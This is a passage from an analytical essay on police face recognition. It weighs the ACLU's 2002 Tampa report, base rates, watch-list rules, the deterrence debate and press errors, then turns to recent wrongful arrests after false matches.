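A false alert rate this low would reverse the result of the base-rate example, making most alerts correct. Among Palm Beach's 140,000 passengers, the software would produce about 0.4 false alerts and 0.7 correct ones in four weeks, assuming it still missed more than half of the wanted people.

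The few remaining errors may not be spread evenly across racial groups. Eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people. The Met said that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether it is significant depends on what share of the people who walked past the cameras were Black. If the share was 40 percent, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten only about 1 percent of the time.

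Critics point to how few scans lead to an arrest. The South West Londoner's *Live facial recognition* puts the 1,010 arrests in 2025 at three for every 10,000 people scanned. This rate is no better a measure of accuracy than Tampa's zero arrests, because it depends mostly on how many wanted people walk past. Big Brother Watch (2025), a British campaign group, objects that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. The police can put people on a watch list for other reasons, so an alert for such a person can still be correct, and the police then need to justify the list rather than the software.

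Like Tampa's logs, arrest counts leave out the people on the list whom the software failed to recognise. They also don't show how many of those arrested the police would soon have found anyway. London's figures show that live face recognition can now find wanted people with very few false alerts, but measuring how many it misses still requires volunteers, as it did at Palm Beach.

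## The report's argument and how it was received

The operator logs give no miss rate, but Stanley and Steinhardt did not need one for their policy argument. They started from the harm face recognition could do and asked its supporters to show a benefit that would justify it:

1. People will abuse face recognition on the street, and its use will spread beyond its first purpose.
2. Its supporters must therefore show that it is highly effective against terrorism and other crimes.
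3. The Tampa records and earlier tests indicate that it is not.
4. Cities should therefore reject it.

Stanley and Steinhardt drew their evidence of abuse from other surveillance tools. Camera operators in Britain, they wrote, watched people of colour disproportionately and often ogled women. The Detroit Free Press had found that Michigan police officers used a law enforcement database to stalk women, track estranged spouses and intimidate political opponents. Face recognition seemed even easier to abuse, because it needs no cooperation from the people it scans. In a footnote, though, they wrote that they were not accusing the Tampa police of misuse and had no evidence of any. Their claim that abuse is inevitable is therefore a prediction, and the logs could hardly have tested it, since officers recorded alerts but not whom they chose to zoom in on.

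"Drawing a Blank" illustrates how the use of face recognition spreads with the move from "purportedly looking for terrorists" at the Super Bowl to looking for petty criminals and runaways in Ybor City. The example is weaker than it sounds, because Graphco had already connected its software to cameras in Ybor City during the week of the game. Still, the Tampa police went from a one-week trial to a year-long one within five months.

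Because the second step puts the burden of proof on the police, the ACLU does not need the logs to show that FaceIt was inaccurate. The logs are weak evidence of that, but good evidence that the police had no benefit to show for using it. The third step no longer holds once a street system regularly finds wanted people, as London's now does, and opponents then need another reason to reject the system.

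### The watch-list rules

Stanley and Steinhardt also based their argument on the department's written guidelines, which let officers add people to the watch list if the police wanted them, if "valuable intelligence can be gathered from contact" with them, or because of their criminal record. According to the guidelines, 20 percent of criminals commit 80 percent of crimes, and identifying them could deter them before they offended. Someone who had served a sentence, or who merely knew something useful, could therefore set off the alarm on every visit to Seventh Avenue.

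Stanley and Steinhardt wrote that the database contained such people, but the guidelines show only that officers could add them. Atick described the list as one of fugitives and missing persons. *Spotlight on Surveillance*, from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, calls the rule "mission creep". This implies that a system for catching criminals had turned into one for finding informants, but there is no sign that the police added the rule later. The department's guidelines did allow a much broader list than Todd had described at the launch.

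The rules were also looser than the manufacturer's own advice. Bowyer reprinted privacy principles in which Visionics gave two examples of people who belonged on a watch list: fugitives with warrants and criminals under court supervision. The company called for federal legislation and said it had been "vigilant in ensuring compliance" among its customers, a claim that is hard to reconcile with the "valuable intelligence" rule. Bowyer suggested that a judge might have to approve each entry, as with a wiretap. Otherwise an officer could track a spouse, or a candidate for office could find out whom an opponent was visiting.

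Stanley and Steinhardt objected to permanently marking some people as "under suspicion" and monitoring them in public. They wrote that the country should decide whether to do this after a full national debate, and not leave the decision to local police departments. This objection applies even if the software works, because the police can follow the people on the list more closely as the software improves.

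### The deterrence defence

Stanley and Steinhardt disputed the idea that face recognition could be useful even if it found nobody, because criminals who believed it worked would stay away. They compared relying on that belief to the Wizard of Oz, since it requires the police to hide the truth about their equipment from the public. They also argued that criminals would move elsewhere, and cited British research in which cameras had not reduced crime even though residents knew about them.

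Research showing no deterrent effect and the claim that cameras move crime elsewhere do not support each other, because cameras can only displace crime if they deter it in the district they watch. The two arguments work better as alternatives, in which the cameras either have no effect or send crime to another district. Bowyer observed that people in the watched district might be quite satisfied if crime moved elsewhere.

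Gates notes that the crime rate in Ybor City did not fall significantly during the experiment. This makes a large deterrent effect unlikely, though a few dozen fugitives could have stayed away without visibly changing the rate.

In *Is face recognition just high-tech snake oil?*, Mike Krause (2002) thought deterrence would explain why it took a records request to discover that Tampa's system was off. That may be so, but Todd confirmed the shutdown when the ACLU telephoned. If the system deterred people only because they believed it was on, that effect could not have lasted long after *Drawing a Blank* came out.

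### Errors in the press

The coverage was often less careful than the report. McCullagh (2002) forwarded Steinhardt's announcement under the heading *ACLU investigation says Tampa facecam system a flop, a farce*, although Stanley and Steinhardt had used neither "flop" nor "farce". Wired reported that a detective had admitted the system was a waste of time. In Stanley and Steinhardt's account, Todd blamed the redistricting and said the department planned to use the system again. The ACLU, not Todd, inferred that the police had not found it valuable.

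Reason's *Fake IDs* reported Todd's explanation correctly, but it also said that imperfect lighting had easily fooled the system. That finding came from Richard Smith's separate trial of FaceIt. Poor lighting probably did cause problems in Ybor City, but Stanley and Steinhardt don't report any evidence of this from the logs. The magazine also said the watch list held 30,000 criminals, which was the number planned for the full system. Atick put the list at about 900.

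Later in 2002, also in Reason, Kopel and Krause counted Rob Milliron's case among "a string of national flops for face scanners", though by their own account a magazine reader, not a scanner, made the mistake. Bowyer found that a New York Times article of December 2001 had also blamed the system. The article wrongly placed the woman in Texas and concluded that the system was not completely accurate.

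Scholars made mistakes too. *Ethical Aspects of Facial Recognition Systems in Public Places* (Brey, 2004) dates the Super Bowl to June 2001, the month FaceIt started up in Ybor City. *Picturing Algorithmic Surveillance* (Introna and Wood, 2004) cites *Drawing a Blank* and states that Tampa abandoned the system because of its false alarms. The ACLU report had suggested only that false alarms might have led the police to raise the threshold. The police later said they ended the project because of the lack of arrests.

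### The exchange with Visionics

Visionics responded on 28 May 2002, two weeks after the ACLU published the Palm Beach results. In a news release it accused "special interests" of "misleading and incorrect" statements, and it suggested to reporters that the ACLU was releasing information selectively. Steinhardt replied in *ACLU Says Manufacturer is Blaming the Messenger for Failure of Face-Recognition Technology* that the ACLU had posted all the performance data it could get. The ACLU had also asked for records from the airports in Fresno and Boston, and its Texas affiliate was preparing a request for Dallas-Fort Worth. Steinhardt wrote that if Visionics had independent findings from these airports or elsewhere, it should publish them all.

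The Boston records were a good answer to the charge that the ACLU had been selective. The ACLU had asked for them before it knew what they contained, and when they came out in 2003 they were also unfavourable.

Visionics also said that a human operator could easily clear false alarms by looking at the two pictures. Steinhardt took this as an admission that the software was no better than people at identifying faces. That doesn't quite follow, because comparing two pictures on a screen is far easier than remembering 900 faces and looking for them in a crowd, which was the software's job.

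He had better support for his claim that an operator could not quickly clear someone who really resembled a person on the list. Introna and Wood describe a false alarm at Fresno airport over a man who looked as if he might be from the Middle East. The FBI detained him, and he had to spend the night in a hotel and fly the next day. The system there raised only about one false alarm for every 750 passengers. Introna and Wood suspect that this low rate made officers take an alarm more seriously, though a single anecdote can't establish that.

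### Critics who feared a working system

When Reason asked Stanley about the technology, he said that discussing reliable face recognition was "science fiction, which is not our line of work". Other critics thought reliable software was the bigger danger. Phil Agre, who taught information studies at the University of California, Los Angeles, argued in his 2001 essay *Your Face Is Not a Bar Code* that cheaper cameras and computers would make it easy to build databases of faces, with or without people's consent. To the question "What do you have to hide?" he answered that democracy requires people to be able to organise out of the government's sight, including when they travel through public places to a private political meeting. A system that recognised every face would make this impossible. Ban the Cams' *Your Face Is Not a Bar Code* (2019) reprints his warning that the time to decide was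 "before the practice becomes entrenched and people start getting hurt". A campaign could still use Agre's argument in 2019, when the claim that the software didn't work was out of date.

Kopel and Krause made both arguments, calling the technology "notoriously unreliable" but writing that the real problems would begin if it ever worked as promised. They expected it to improve because the Departments of Justice and Defense had given about $46 million to its development by June 2001. Their example was the Denver police, who had kept files on about 3,000 people and 200 organisations, including Amnesty International and a Quaker group. Manpower had been the main limit on this spying. They argued that with a camera and the state's driving licence photographs, the police could list everyone at a rally.

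Kopel and Krause also replied to Todd's point that nobody can expect privacy on a public street. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), the Supreme Court required a warrant for electronic eavesdropping, even though an officer who merely overheard a conversation from the pavement had never needed one. New technology had changed what counted as a search. They thought that tracking most people's movements might be a comparable change, but admitted that the courts might not agree.

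Introna and Wood were more concerned with bias. They called face recognition a "silent" technology, because it can run unseen on existing cameras and few people can inspect how it works. They cited research in which one type of software recognised African-American, Asian and older people more easily than others. If operators raised the threshold to reduce false alarms, they argued, these groups would set off a larger share of those that remained. But the research concerns how well the software matches two pictures of the same person, so it does not establish this. A false alarm depends on how closely two different people resemble each other, and a distinctive face could be easy to recognise and seldom cause one. False alarm rates may still differ between groups, but researchers have to measure them separately.

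Gates argued in 2010 that the Tampa failure was not only technical. In her view, the police wanted to reassure visitors who were afraid of crime, and for that they needed both a working tool and a success story, preferably the arrest of a murderer or a sex offender. Without one, they had a system that had caught nobody and that opponents described as a power grab. The short watch list and the small share of faces captured support her main point. She also pointed out that nobody seriously considered removing the cameras. The dispute over face recognition may have made ordinary video surveillance look moderate by comparison.

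### Useless and dangerous at once

Bowyer argued that the ACLU's position was contradictory, because a tool that does not work cannot endanger anyone's privacy, and one that does endanger it should be of some use to the police. He partly resolved the contradiction by suggesting that the technology might be useless now and become both useful and threatening later. Kopel and Krause believed roughly the same thing, and it is a good reason to write rules early, but it does not explain why a system that fails today would be dangerous today.

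Stanley and Steinhardt (2003) gave a better answer in *Bigger Monster, Weaker Chains*. They wrote that a system too unreliable for security could still violate the privacy of many people who passed it, and of others it wrongly reported as having been there. To catch one terrorist at an airport, a system must recognise him on the day and raise few false alarms, but to track ordinary people it only has to be right fairly often.

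Introna and Wood's figures can illustrate this. They estimated that, in poor conditions, the best software of 2002 might pick the right person out of 5.5 million only 32 percent of the time. Suppose the police used it to put a name to every face at ten cameras that a woman passes in a day. If the errors are independent, the chance that it names her correctly at least once is

1 − 0.68^10 ≈ 98 percent.

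About seven of the ten entries would have someone else's name. This record would be nearly useless for finding a fugitive, but it would still show some of the woman's movements and show false ones for seven other people.

False alarms can also do harm, as the man at Fresno found. People may change their behaviour if they think a camera can identify them, even if it can't. Anyone who defends a system as a deterrent when it finds nobody has to accept this, because deterrence also depends on what people believe. If that belief can keep a thief away from Ybor City, it may also keep someone away from a demonstration.

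Bowyer's objection therefore fails logically, but it points to a weakness in the ACLU's campaign. By emphasizing the technology's failures so heavily, the ACLU invited the reply that better software would resolve its objections.

### From street cameras to wrongful arrests

The ACLU was still arguing in September 2003 that face recognition failed, citing Tampa, Boston and Virginia Beach as "mounting evidence that it doesn't work". But *Bigger Monster, Weaker Chains*, which Stanley and Steinhardt had published in January 2003, was mostly about what surveillance could do if it worked. They wrote that a woman who spends a day in shops, a café and a museum is in public throughout, yet her life is still private because only she has an overall view of it. In another example, a Black man goes to a colleague's barbecue in a white suburb. After a crime nearby, the police run face recognition on camera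 footage, identify him and question him at home.

The police in that example use face recognition differently from the police in Tampa. In Ybor City, officers compared passers-by with a list of people they were looking for. In a search with a still image, police look for faces similar to an unknown suspect's in a large database. This is the use that has since led to wrongful arrests in the United States. The Perpetual Lineup's *A Risk Framework for Law Enforcement Face Recognition* notes that courts have generally been stricter about searches that track people in real time than about those that look into the past. But a search of the past can also put an innocent person in jail, even someone who was never near a camera.

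In 2026 the ACLU sued two Florida police departments on behalf of Robert Dillon, who was arrested after a false face recognition match. According to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*, police were looking for a man who had tried to lure a young girl at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. They ran grainy surveillance pictures through the software, which returned Dillon with a similarity score of 93 percent. A restaurant employee then picked his photograph out of a line-up, and the police got a warrant. Dillon lived more than 300 miles away and says he had never been to the town. Officers arrested him in August 2024, and prosecutors cleared him after he sent them text messages indicating that he had been at work on the day of the incident.

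The 93 percent, like the 8.5 in Tampa, is a similarity score, not a probability. The line-up was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the software had chosen Dillon for his resemblance to the man in the pictures, and a witness who had seen that man could easily make the same mistake. In Tampa, an officer could check a passer-by's identification within minutes of a false alarm, but Dillon had no chance to object until after his arrest.

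Biometric Update counts Dillon as the fifteenth person wrongfully arrested after a false match. Most of the others were Black, while Dillon is white. The count is a poor guide to how often searches go wrong, because it covers only known cases and nobody has compared it with the number of searches. But the cases do show that false matches harm people, which Stanley and Steinhardt could not show for Tampa in 2002.

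Biometric Update puts most of the blame on the police, who are supposed to treat a match as a lead and investigate further. Guariglia (2025), in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, doubts that such rules are enough. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, he cites a Washington Post investigation which found that officers routinely ignore them and arrest the most likely match. The foundation wants to ban police use "whether it is fully accurate or not", which is closer to Agre's position than to that of *Drawing a Blank*. The ACLU still calls the technology unreliable, but it now objects to the software picking out innocent people, whereas in Tampa it objected mostly to the software missing wanted people. More accurate software should reduce these false matches but may not end them, because the top result is always the wrong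 person if the real culprit's photograph is not in the database.
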